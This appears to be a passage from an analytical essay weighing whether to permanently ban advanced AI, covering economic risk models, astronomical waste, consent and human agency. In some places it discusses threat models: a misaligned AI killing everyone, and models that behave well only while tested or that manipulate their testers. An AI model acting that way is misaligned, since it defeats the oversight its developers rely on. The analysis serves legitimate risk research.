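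In this model, the planner should continue using the AI as long as yearly growth is greater than the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is usually estimated to be worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the value is roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner should stop when the value reaches 10. With a 2% risk, the limit is 5, which Americans have already passed, so the best choice is to relinquish the AI from the start.

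A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to enjoy and less need of extra money. How fast its value rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income improves life by the same amount. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that the planner uses the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, with a one in three chance that everyone dies along the way.

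If γ is 2, extra income loses its value much faster. On Jones's scale, where death counts as 0, an average American life today counts as 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. The planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57%, and accepts a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years with a risk of about 2%. In a later talk, Jones (2025) remarked that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people in rich countries would do better with more years to enjoy what they have.

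People could agree on all the facts about AI and still disagree about whether to build it. Poor people should also be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because extra income benefits them more. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about the worst off, but for a different reason.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk on the day people start using the AI, which is closer to Bostrom's launch. He then asks how high that risk can be before the planner should refuse. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. In some versions, the AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200.

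| How quickly extra income loses value | 10% growth only | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ about 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible than 1, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of only a few percent. But halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than 25 percent. Jones says longer life and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how many years people live, and the value of extra years falls more slowly than the value of extra dollars.

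His 26.5% and 29% are close to the 33% that Bostrom's formula gives when success adds only 20 years of life. The two models make different assumptions, so the closeness is partly a coincidence. In both, however, longer life would justify a large risk, while wealth alone would not, at least for people who are already comfortable. On both accounts, the main thing people alive today would lose through permanent relinquishment is medical progress.

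Jones's planner counts later generations too, so it doesn't follow a strict person-affecting view. This changes the results when the planner gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer. Jones admits that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Bostrom's critics attacked this equivalence, and Jones says that rejecting it could lead to more cautious limits.

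These limits fall on either side of the median expert estimates. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Either figure is too high for someone with a γ of 2 or 3 who expects only faster growth, but easily low enough for someone who expects the death rate to halve. So the argument again depends on medical benefits, and in particular on how soon they would arrive.

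Jones has since become more cautious about the timing. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that an economy is like a chain, with its output limited by the weakest links. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and Jones calculated in a talk that even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The large gains come only after AI has automated nearly all the other tasks, which could take decades. The harms could come much sooner, since breaking a single link can do great damage. His example is someone using AI to hack into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

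Bostrom's model assumes that the 1,400-year lives begin on the day of the launch. If they began 20 years later, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 95% without discounting, but from 44% to 21% with a 3% discount rate. A delay matters most to people who are impatient or too old to wait for the treatment.

People can also pay to reduce the risk from AI, rather than either accepting it or giving up the technology. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. Jones uses this valuation to estimate how much the United States should spend on making AI safer if it cares only about people now alive. His main case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within about ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of this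 risk. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of national income a year. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, although in a third of them the best amount is nothing, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

Spending 15.8% of national income for a decade would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67% in the main case. Permanent relinquishment would eliminate the risk, but 1% is already below every limit in the table above, including the 1.9% for someone who gains only faster growth and for whom extra income quickly loses value.

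## What the long-term future would lose

The impersonal view counts the good of everyone who might ever live. On this view, the eight billion people alive today are a very small share of those whom permanent relinquishment would affect. If humanity lasts another million years, nearly all the people who will ever live have yet to be born. Bostrom worked out many of the implications in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

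### What a delay costs

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" starts from the energy of the stars, which is draining away unused. It estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars, and supposes that an average star could support ten billion people. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential human lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. If computers ran simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

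Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades or centuries loses a tiny fraction of the time available, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years and every year were worth the same, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain 1%. So someone who counts all future lives equally should accept a delay of ten million years in return for one percentage point less existential risk.

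The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives an even lower estimate of what humanity would lose by waiting. Some galaxies pass permanently out of reach every year because the universe is expanding, but in *The precipice* (2020) he estimates that humanity loses only about one part in five billion of its potential this way each year. At that rate, the loss from a century's pause would be one part in 50 million. The pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than two millionths of a percentage point, provided that waiting brought no dangers of its own.

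The same reasoning counts heavily against a ban that never ends. A pause is justified because humanity goes on to use the future it has protected, but under permanent relinquishment humanity may never use most of that future. A reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, not from expanding late. Permanent relinquishment is a failure to expand and might lose nearly everything, while a ten-million-year pause only delays expansion and loses 1%.

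### Relinquishment as an existential catastrophe

The argument that never building advanced AI would itself be an existential catastrophe has three premises:

1. Most of the value that humanity could ever create lies in a technologically mature future, in which people can do nearly everything that the laws of nature allow.
2. Humanity can't reach that future without advanced AI.
3. Permanent relinquishment is irreversible.

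If all three are true, relinquishment would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, which meets Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe just as extinction does. It seems to meet Ord's too. He writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he distinguishes a world without people, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is stuck in a terrible form. A pleasant but stagnant world doesn't fit easily into any of these, because it isn't terrible, though it is much less good than it might have been.

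A 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, combines these premises to estimate the loss. In its scenario, humanity gives up advanced AI out of fear and lives much as it does now for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills everyone. The author supposes that this future would achieve about a billionth of the possible value. Compared with a future that achieves half, that is practically zero, so the essay treats stagnation as a loss on the scale of extinction. It concludes that a moratorium carries its own risk, which people worried about the long-term future should take into account, but it doesn't call for rushing AI development.

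The billionth is a guess, and its accuracy depends on how far humanity would otherwise have spread. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) collects estimates of how many people could live in the future, most of which assume that Earth can support ten billion lives a century. At that rate, a stagnant humanity that lasted 100,000 years would have about 10^13 lives. If people would otherwise have stayed on Earth for 500 million years, that is one part in 5,000 of the lives that were possible. If they would have settled the solar system, it is one part in 10^14, and if they would have filled the Milky Way, one part in 10^23. A billionth is far too low in the first case and far too high in the other two.

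The first premise doesn't require the value of the future to be just the sum of the lives in it. Someone who cares about variety, for instance, might think that a galaxy full of similar civilisations is hardly better than one. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the conclusion still holds if at least one important part of what matters keeps adding up as the population grows. People who think that no part does, or that creating happy people is morally neutral, can reject the premise.

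The third premise is true by definition, but for any actual ban it is the weakest of the three, because most bans would probably end. It is also unclear what would be irreversible, since people living under the ban could in principle repeal it on any day, so their potential would still be there, unused. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value. If it means lost potential, a free society that declined advanced AI for ever might never suffer one. If it means lost expected value, the catastrophe happens when it becomes clear that nobody will ever lift the ban. But on that definition, relinquishing a technology that would almost certainly have killed everyone is not a catastrophe, because it raises the expected value of the future.

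### The break-even risk

Suppose that a successful launch of advanced AI leads to a future worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a future without advanced AI is worth *v*. If the catastrophe risk is *x*, building now has an expected value of (1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × 0, or 1 − *x*. Never building has a value of *v*. Building now is therefore better than never building whenever

*x* < 1 − *v*

With the essay's figure of a billionth, the break-even risk is 99.9999999%. If *v* is 0.1, it is 90%, and if *v* is 0.5, it is 50%. Bostrom's person-affecting model gives 97%, which is between the first two.

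The first of these results is hard to accept. It implies that a government should launch a system that is 99.99% likely to kill everyone rather than permanently relinquish advanced AI, because a one in 10,000 chance of a vast future outweighs the certainty of an ordinary one. Philosophers call this reasoning fanaticism, and many treat it as a reason to doubt the theory behind it. Someone who shares that doubt can still think permanent relinquishment is very bad, but can't use the formula to calculate how bad.

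The formula also leaves out waiting, which is the best option on the impersonal view. If the catastrophe risk is 20% today and would be 2% after a century of safety research, building in a century has a value of about 0.98, compared with 0.8 for building now. Never building is worse the smaller *v* is, but waiting a century loses one part in 50 million of the value whatever *v* is.

*v* is an average over all the ways an AI-free future might go, not just the value of one in which people stay much as they are now until a volcano wipes them out. If there is a 1% chance that people would reach technological maturity by some other route, *v* is at least 0.01, which is ten million times the essay's figure of a billionth. Anyone who accepts the essay's figure has to be almost perfectly certain that no other route exists, or that people wouldn't live to complete it.

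### Whether life without advanced AI would be grim

"If we never get AI, I expect the future to be short and grim," Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. He thinks humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. If it didn't, he expects some mixture of stagnation, totalitarianism, mob rule and collapsing birth rates to impoverish the world over a few generations. He puts the chance that, without AI, we end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years at more than 50%, compared with about 20% for AI destroying the world. He had not worried much about these trends before because he expected new technology to change everything before they became critical. He does not conclude that AI companies should speed up, and thinks short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

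Heninger considers each of these a real problem, but thinks none comes close to a 50% chance of death or dystopia. He cites Ord's estimate that synthetic biology has about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, and notes that governments already regulate this research heavily. He expects the median person in 2123 to be much richer than today even without advanced AI, and he is hopeful about fusion power and space settlement. Political trends look bad over the past decade but wonderful over the past century, and he thinks a forecast for the next century should use both. He describes a world without advanced AI as "clearly not optimal, but also far from dystopian", with people continuing to make slow progress as they do now.

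One commenter on his essay found it suspicious that so many people had become gloomy about a world without AI at the same time. The commenter argued that five years earlier, most of them expected to wait more than 30 years for advanced AI and did not call the wait an existential risk, and that little had happened since to justify the change except that their AI forecasts had shifted. This argument questions their motives, so they could still be right, but it is a reason not to treat their agreement as independent evidence.

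Another commenter distinguished between two questions, what the absence of advanced AI would imply about the world and what a ban would do. Learning that nobody had built advanced AI by 2123 would be bad news, because one of the most likely explanations is a war or a collapse that stopped everything else too. But a government considering a ban needs to know the ban's effects, and a world that gave up AI by treaty might be doing well. Some of the pessimism about life without AI may come from answering the first question instead of the second.

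Alexander's 50% covers both extinction and a collapse like Venezuela's, and the difference matters a great deal on the impersonal view. Extinction is permanent, but countries can recover from such a collapse, and a few bad centuries are a small loss in a future of millions of years. His 50% therefore overstates the part of the risk that would lower *v*, unless the collapse led to extinction or could never end.

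The time available depends on the risk per year or century, and small differences compound. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* reports Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance that humanity's future ends this century, but that includes the risk from AI, which a successful ban would largely remove. It also reports that a supervolcano is about 100 times as likely to threaten civilisation in the next century as all asteroids and comets together. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids at about one in a million, so the chance from supervolcanoes is roughly 1 in 10,000.

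| Risk of extinction per century | Where the figure comes from | Humanity survives 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Supervolcanoes | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 in 30 | Ord on synthetic biology | 71% | 3% |
| 1 in 5 | A pessimistic example that Thorstad uses | 11% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 2 | Alexander, if every bad outcome were extinction | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Natural hazards alone would leave humanity plenty of time. The danger comes from technology, and it is debatable whether a ban on advanced AI would reduce or increase it. Bostrom expects the risk in a world without superintelligence to grow as other powerful technologies appear, and thinks an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. Heninger isn't sure that more powerful AI would improve biosecurity at all. He adds that if someone thinks AI is more dangerous than synthetic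 biology, it makes little sense to build AI as a defence against synthetic biology.

### Slower routes to the same future

The second premise of the argument is that people need advanced AI to reach a mature future, and the 2025 essay defends it mostly on grounds of speed and scale. Scientific projects that would take people thousands of years might take AI far less time, and settling other star systems would almost certainly require machines that can act on their own. The author concedes that a good long-term future may not need all of this, and claims only that without AI such a future is so unlikely as to be practically infeasible.

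On the impersonal view, though, delay is not much of an objection. By Ord's figure, a route that takes 100,000 years loses one part in 50,000 of what humanity could reach. The premise therefore has to mean that people could never get there, or would die out first. Ord describes four stages to settling another star: accelerating, surviving the voyage, slowing down and building a base. These would be immensely hard for people, but it isn't obvious that any of them requires a machine that matches human intellect, since a crewed ship would have human minds aboard. Neighbouring stars are about five light-years apart, a 50-year trip at a tenth of the speed of light.

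The time needed and the table above give a rough value for *v*. Suppose there is an even chance that a route without advanced AI exists, that it takes 1,000 years, and that the danger passes once people complete it. With a risk of 1 in 30 per century, *v* is half of 71%, or about 0.36, and the break-even risk is 64%. If the route takes 10,000 years, *v* falls to about 0.02 and the break-even risk rises to 98%. With a risk of 1 in 5 per century, the break-even risk is 95% even for the 1,000-year route. These inputs are invented, but *v* would be close to a billionth only under an extreme assumption about survival or feasibility.

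Without AI, people might still speed up technological progress by making themselves more intelligent. The genetically engineered geniuses whom Yudkowsky and Soares propose could also work on fusion, medicine or spacecraft. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubts that this would happen. He considers genetic enhancement the only other technology that could change the world's direction, and thinks it "even more bannable" than AI. A ban on AI need not lead to a ban on enhancement, however. Start-ups are now preparing to edit embryos, which suggests that restraint on one technology can weaken while restraint on the other grows. But a society that had banned AI for a thousand years out of caution about new kinds of minds might well be just as cautious about genetically enhanced people.

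A ban on advanced AI would definitely rule out simulated human minds running on computers, because they would match people at intellectual work and so count as advanced AI. Bostrom estimates that the supercluster could support 10^23 biological people at a time, or 10^38 simulated lives per century. If simulated lives matter as much as biological ones, then even a humanity that settled every star without advanced AI would achieve only about 1/10^15 of what was possible. If they don't matter, or if computers can't have experiences at all, an AI-free humanity could in principle achieve all of it. This disagreement about which lives count affects *v* more than almost any disagreement about engineering.

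### How long to wait

The physicist Damon Binder combined background danger with improving safety in a simple model. The model weighs risks that we should address as quickly as possible against risks that we should address as carefully as possible, a distinction drawn by Ord's interviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Background dangers, such as engineered plagues, put humanity at risk every year. Launching superintelligence is a single dangerous step that, if it succeeds, ends humanity's exposure to them.

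Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence would let humanity achieve its full potential, that an unaligned one would kill everyone, and that the only goal is to maximise the chance of success. If people launch at time *t*, that chance is the probability of surviving until then multiplied by the probability that the launch works. Waiting another year makes the launch more likely to work but makes people less likely to survive until then. As Bostrom notes in summarising the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk.

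If safety work reduces the catastrophe risk at a rate *r* and the background risk is *d* a year, people should wait until the catastrophe risk falls to *d*/(*r* + *d*). In the last section's example, where the catastrophe risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a background risk of 0.1% a year means waiting about 38 years and launching at a risk of just under 1%. In the person-affecting version, the best wait was 9.4 years, with a launch risk of 19%. The results differ because the loss from waiting in Bostrom's model is the lives of those who die in the meantime, while in Binder's it is only the chance that humanity dies out.

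The table uses the background risks from the earlier one and starts from a catastrophe risk of 50%.

| Background risk per century | If risk from AI falls 10% a year | If it falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Wait 103 years, launch at 0.001% | Wait about 850 years, launch at 0.01% |
| 1 in 30 | Wait 48 years, launch at 0.3% | Wait about 270 years, launch at 3% |
| 1 in 5 | Wait 30 years, launch at 2% | Wait about 100 years, launch at 18% |
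| 1 in 2 | Wait 20 years, launch at 6% | Wait 20 years, launch at 41% |

So people who disagree about how grim the world would be without AI should also disagree about how long to delay it. If safety research is slow, their answers should differ by a factor of about 40. Even the longest delay in the table, about 850 years, ends in a launch. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so in Binder's model any chance of success is better than never trying.

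That last result follows from giving an AI-free future no value (*v* = 0). If *v* is 0.36 and safety research stalls while the risk of catastrophe is still above 64%, never launching is best. The model also assumes that an aligned system would permanently end all other risks.

Binder also concludes that a government could have reason to launch advanced AI while the risk is still too high for humanity. A state that fears for its own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity does, since a war could destroy it and leave most people alive. If it put its own risk at 1% a year, it should launch once the risk from AI fell to about 9%, nearly ten times the level that is best for humanity in the example. Better safety techniques could then do harm if they lowered the risk enough for that state to launch, but not enough for humanity to accept it. A worldwide ban would prevent this for as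 long as it held.

### Doubts about an astronomical future

Thorstad doubts that the expected value of the future is nearly as large as these arguments assume. In *High risk, low reward* he supposes that every century has the same value and the same risk *r* of extinction. The future is then worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries in expectation, which is 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century but only four if it is 20%. The higher people think existential risk is, therefore, the less value they should expect from the future, and the less reason they have to think that protecting it matters astronomically more than anything else.

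Thorstad considers several ways to escape this. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the twentieth twenty times, and so on, the future at 20% risk is worth 20 centuries. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 180, but neither figure is astronomical. The best escape is what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. He doesn't think the evidence for it is good.

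How much relinquishment would lose depends on whether advanced AI would end the time of perils. If a successful launch cut the risk from 20% to 1% per century, the future would be worth 99 centuries instead of four, so *v* would be 0.04 and the break-even risk 96%. If it left the risk at 20% but made every century five times as good, *v* would be 0.2 and the break-even risk 80%. Advanced AI might also make the world more dangerous even after a successful launch, for example by making new weapons easier to invent. If the risk were 5% per century with AI and 1% without it, each century with AI would have to be more than five times as good to match the AI-free future. Otherwise *v* would be above 1, and never building advanced AI would be best even if the launch itself were perfectly safe.

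Thorstad also objects that most estimates of future lives count how many people the universe could hold, not how many are likely to be born. Fertility has been below replacement for decades in most rich countries. He cites a projection that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. That is three or four times the number already alive. If advanced AI would not change this, the impersonal loss from relinquishment is not much bigger than the person-affecting one. If AI would lead to many more births by giving parents robot help, or if simulated minds count, the impersonal loss is much bigger. Techno-optimists expect technology to raise birth rates, but Thorstad replies that washing machines, disposable diapers and shorter working hours did not.

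Humanity might spread through space slowly even if it wanted to spread. Thorstad supposes that a new settlement would need about 1,000 years to become crowded enough to send out its own settlers. At a 20% risk of dying out per century, a settlement would have an 11% chance of lasting that long. Having settlements on several planets would make it less likely that all of them are lost, but only if some disasters, such as a plague, stay on one planet.

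*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply from December 2025, accepts that such corrections reduce the expected value of the future but denies that they reduce it enough. On one estimate, the future might hold as many as 10^52 people. Even a small chance that humanity reaches a state where extinction risk is close to zero is still enormous when multiplied by that number.

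This is a fair reply to someone who is certain the perils will never end. But the same reasoning raises the value of an AI-free future. If a 1% chance of lasting safety is enough to keep the future's expected value astronomical, then a 1% chance that people could reach that safety without advanced AI is enough to keep *v* at 0.01 or more. It is inconsistent to count small chances only when valuing the future with AI.

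### Whether a world run by misaligned AI is worth nothing

The formula gives extinction a value of 0, which makes sense for a plague or an asteroid. But a misaligned AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might be able to settle the stars itself. It is an open question whether anything it did would be good. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe allows for this. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he refers to humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he says the word should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. If the AIs that replaced us were such agents and lived good lives, his definition might not count our replacement as a catastrophe.

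If a world run by misaligned AI is worth *m*, building now beats never building when

*x* < (1 − *v*)/(1 − *m*)

With *v* at 0.5 and *m* at 0.1, the break-even risk rises from 50% to 56%. If *m* is as large as *v*, it reaches 100%, so no catastrophe risk of this kind could justify relinquishment. For someone who thinks an AI-free future is worth a billionth of what is possible, a very slight hope that the AIs' civilisation would be valuable is enough to reach that conclusion. If there were one chance in a million that it was as good as ours could have been, and it was otherwise worthless, *m* would be a thousand times *v*.

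Most people who worry about misaligned AI would set *m* close to zero. An AI could pursue its goals effectively without feeling anything, and a galaxy of unfeeling machines might contain nothing of value to anyone. An agent that can reason about morality also won't necessarily act morally. A system that had killed eight billion people to achieve its goals would be a poor moral successor to humanity, though its descendants might treat one another better than it treated us.

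The value of *m* could be negative. If the AIs suffered on a large scale, their world would be worse than an empty one. With *m* at −1, the break-even risk falls to 45% when *v* is 0.1 and to 25% when *v* is 0.5.

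## Consent, human dignity and suffering as reasons to give up AI

A government could accept every figure in the last two sections and still refuse to build advanced AI. It might believe that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent, that a good human life doesn't need superintelligence, or that preventing terrible suffering matters more than adding happy lives.

### Whether a few people may take the risk for everyone

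In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University, imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company faces a similar choice with each powerful new model, except that nobody knows the probability of disaster, there is far more to gain and to lose, and the people at risk are not asked.

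On the consent argument, a large expected benefit does not give developers the right to impose the risk on people without their consent. A surgeon who operated on a stranger without asking would be acting wrongly even if the operation was very likely to succeed. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery leaves out this problem because his patient chooses the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

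The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for imposing a risk on the public without asking, since the public knew nothing about it. Physicists on the Manhattan Project thought it very unlikely that the test would ignite the atmosphere, but their report on the question still called further work "highly desirable".

Consent is hard to apply to eight billion people. In medicine each patient can refuse treatment, but if everyone had a veto over AI, a single refusal would forbid it permanently. Häggström concedes that such a rule would prohibit any project that affects many people, and so most of the technological progress that has made people richer. The same rule would also let a dying patient veto a ban on advanced AI, since a ban affects everyone too.

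He therefore asks for collective consent. In 2025 he wanted elections in which AI risk was central and voters were well informed about it. In his later essay he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. People who voted no would still face the risk, so this protects them less than individual consent protects a patient. Governments already impose risks on dissenters in this way when they license an airport or a chemical plant, though those risks are much smaller.

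### Whether the public accepts the risk

AI companies do not seem to have majority consent even in the United States, where most of the leading ones are based. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe.

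These polls don't show support for permanent relinquishment. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful AI, but only until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

The published questions are mostly about speed, trust and control, and don't measure what risk people would accept in return for a stated benefit. Häggström expects most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. One reader of his blog replied that a 1% risk would be well worth it, that even 20% deserved serious thought, and that Häggström shouldn't take the result of a referendum for granted. Häggström admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, but said people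 should at least be asked.

American polls are also weak evidence about the majority he wants. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Most poor people live outside the United States, and nobody knows how they would vote.

### The deaths a ban would allow

The main objection is that a ban also imposes deaths without consent, since many of the people whom advanced AI could have saved would have had no say in it. Bostrom answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

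According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 160 million expected deaths, about as many people as ordinarily die in two and a half years. If advanced AI could prevent most ordinary deaths, a ban of several years could lead to more expected deaths than launching it at that risk.

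Defenders of the consent argument can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Most people judge a driver who runs over a pedestrian far more harshly than someone who could have given money to a malaria charity and didn't. On this view, developers whose AI killed everyone would have caused those deaths, while a government that banned AI would only have failed to prevent deaths from disease.

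This reply is weaker than it looks, because a government that banned AI would be withholding help and also stopping other people from helping, under threat of prison. Suppose the police turn back a volunteer who is driving medicine to a village where people are dying. If the villagers die, it isn't enough for the police to say that they merely failed to save them.

Now suppose the van might also explode and kill everyone along the road. The police then have a good reason to stop it, whether or not stopping it counts as causing the villagers' deaths. The villagers have a strong claim to the medicine but no right to endanger the people on the road to get it. Medical research follows the same principle. Challenge trials used volunteers, and few people think the researchers would have been justified in infecting unwilling strangers because the vaccine would save more lives than the trial took.

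But this better reply depends on the size of the danger. Police let petrol tankers through towns every day, although one occasionally explodes. If safety research made the risk from advanced AI comparable to other risks that societies accept, a government could no longer justify keeping a ban that blocks the medicine. The consent argument is therefore strong if the risk is in the double digits, as Häggström believes, and weak if it is one in a million. At that level, even he isn't prepared to call a release wrong on the basis of the 8,000 expected deaths alone.

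The consent argument supports a conditional prohibition, which would lift once the risk was low and the public had consented. It doesn't support permanent relinquishment, because people could later consent. A ban that nobody could ever lift would also bind later generations who had never voted on it.

Häggström also wants a higher standard of proof, which would require developers to show before release that the risk is small. He warns against applying a threshold like Aaronson's separately to each model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He doesn't think present safety tests could meet his standard. Testers can't try every situation a model will encounter, a capable model might behave well only while being tested, and a model skilled at manipulation could manipulate the testers. If he is right and nobody finds better tests,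 the conditional prohibition would last indefinitely.

### Having enough already

Three years after Joy called for relinquishment, the environmental writer Bill McKibben made a different case for it in *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003). Joy feared disaster, but McKibben worried mainly about the new technologies working as intended. He wrote mostly about genetically engineering children, but extended the argument to nanotechnology and intelligent robots. McKibben, a keen runner, asked what finishing a marathon would mean to someone whose parents had bought the genes for endurance. He argued that human limits, including mortality, give people's choices their meaning, and that people in rich countries already have enough to live well.

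McKibben would object even to a perfectly safe superintelligence, because human effort would matter less if a machine could do better science than any scientist and write better novels than any novelist. Safety research can reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it can't remove this objection. His argument is the most direct support for permanent relinquishment, because no discovery would make the ban unnecessary.

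Critics can object that a healthy, prosperous American may have enough, but a man losing his memory to Alzheimer's disease does not. McKibben's defenders could answer that most of the world's poor lack things that already exist, such as clean water, vaccines and reliable electricity, and that providing these takes money and decent government rather than superintelligence. That is true of much poverty but not of Alzheimer's, which has no cure.

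Another objection to McKibben's fear that superior machines would leave people without purpose is that people already find meaning in things machines do better. A car can cover the marathon route in half an hour without spoiling the race for the runners. Chess players kept playing after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom argues that life could stay meaningful even if nobody needed to work, though Häggström suspects that most readers will find its scenarios repellent. McKibben's fear seems too strong, at least for games and hobbies. It is more convincing for people whose purpose comes from being needed, such as a nurse or a research chemist.

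People who only want to keep their own limits can do so without a ban. The Amish, one of McKibben's examples of a society that benefits from renouncing technology, decide what to adopt by considering its effect on their community, and they don't ask their neighbours to give up cars.

### Keeping people in charge

Anthony Aguirre gives the best reply to the suggestion that people could simply opt out of AI. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), argues that competition would push people to hand over decisions even if the AI did only what they asked. Students already feel they must use AI because their classmates do. A chief executive or general whose rivals let AI make faster and better decisions would have to do the same. The AI's advice would be good "over and over again", until the human's job was to click "yes, go ahead".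 Each step would be voluntary, but eventually nobody could turn the systems off, any more than people can now turn off the internet.

The worry about agency, meaning people's ability to run their own affairs, holds up better than the worry about purpose. The Amish can live without cars, but they couldn't avoid living under a government or an economy run by AI. Many Americans seem to share this concern. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an August 2026 survey in which people were somewhat comfortable with a role for AI as long as it didn't make the final decision.

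A ban could also threaten agency if enforcing it eventually required the kind of surveillance Barnett fears. Someone who cares about agency might then have to choose between living under police surveillance and being managed by machines.

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes an indefinite limit on the computation that anyone may use to train or run an AI. Aguirre claims that humanity could still get nearly all the benefits it really wants from systems within the limit, and that many of the supposed benefits of more powerful systems are as dangerous as they are useful.

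There is some evidence that tool AI, which can't act on its own, could advance medicine. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that does little except predict the shapes of proteins, earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But finding a protein's shape is only an early step towards making a drug, and with tool AI people would still have to do the later steps. Tool AI would probably deliver many of the same cures as advanced AI, but too late for many of today's patients.

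The claim that tools could deliver "nearly all" of the benefits is also a strong one, and no one has a good estimate of the real share. In Bostrom's simplest model, the highest catastrophe risk worth accepting to build advanced AI is 97% if tools deliver none of the extra years of life, 87% if they deliver 10% of them, and about 10% if they deliver 90%.

It is also unclear where the limit should be. In early 2024 Aguirre thought AI would match typical people on a wide range of intellectual tasks once it was trained with about 10^25 operations, and he wanted to stop not far beyond the best systems of the time. Leading models have since been trained with well over that amount. A government that adopted his plan now would have to either withdraw products people already use or set a higher limit and accept more of the delegation he fears.

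Aguirre's slogan is "Not now, perhaps not ever". Much of his case is that nobody knows how to control such systems, and that could change. His position therefore amounts to a prohibition that later generations could lift if they found a way to stay in charge. Anyone who shares McKibben's view would want the prohibition to be permanent.

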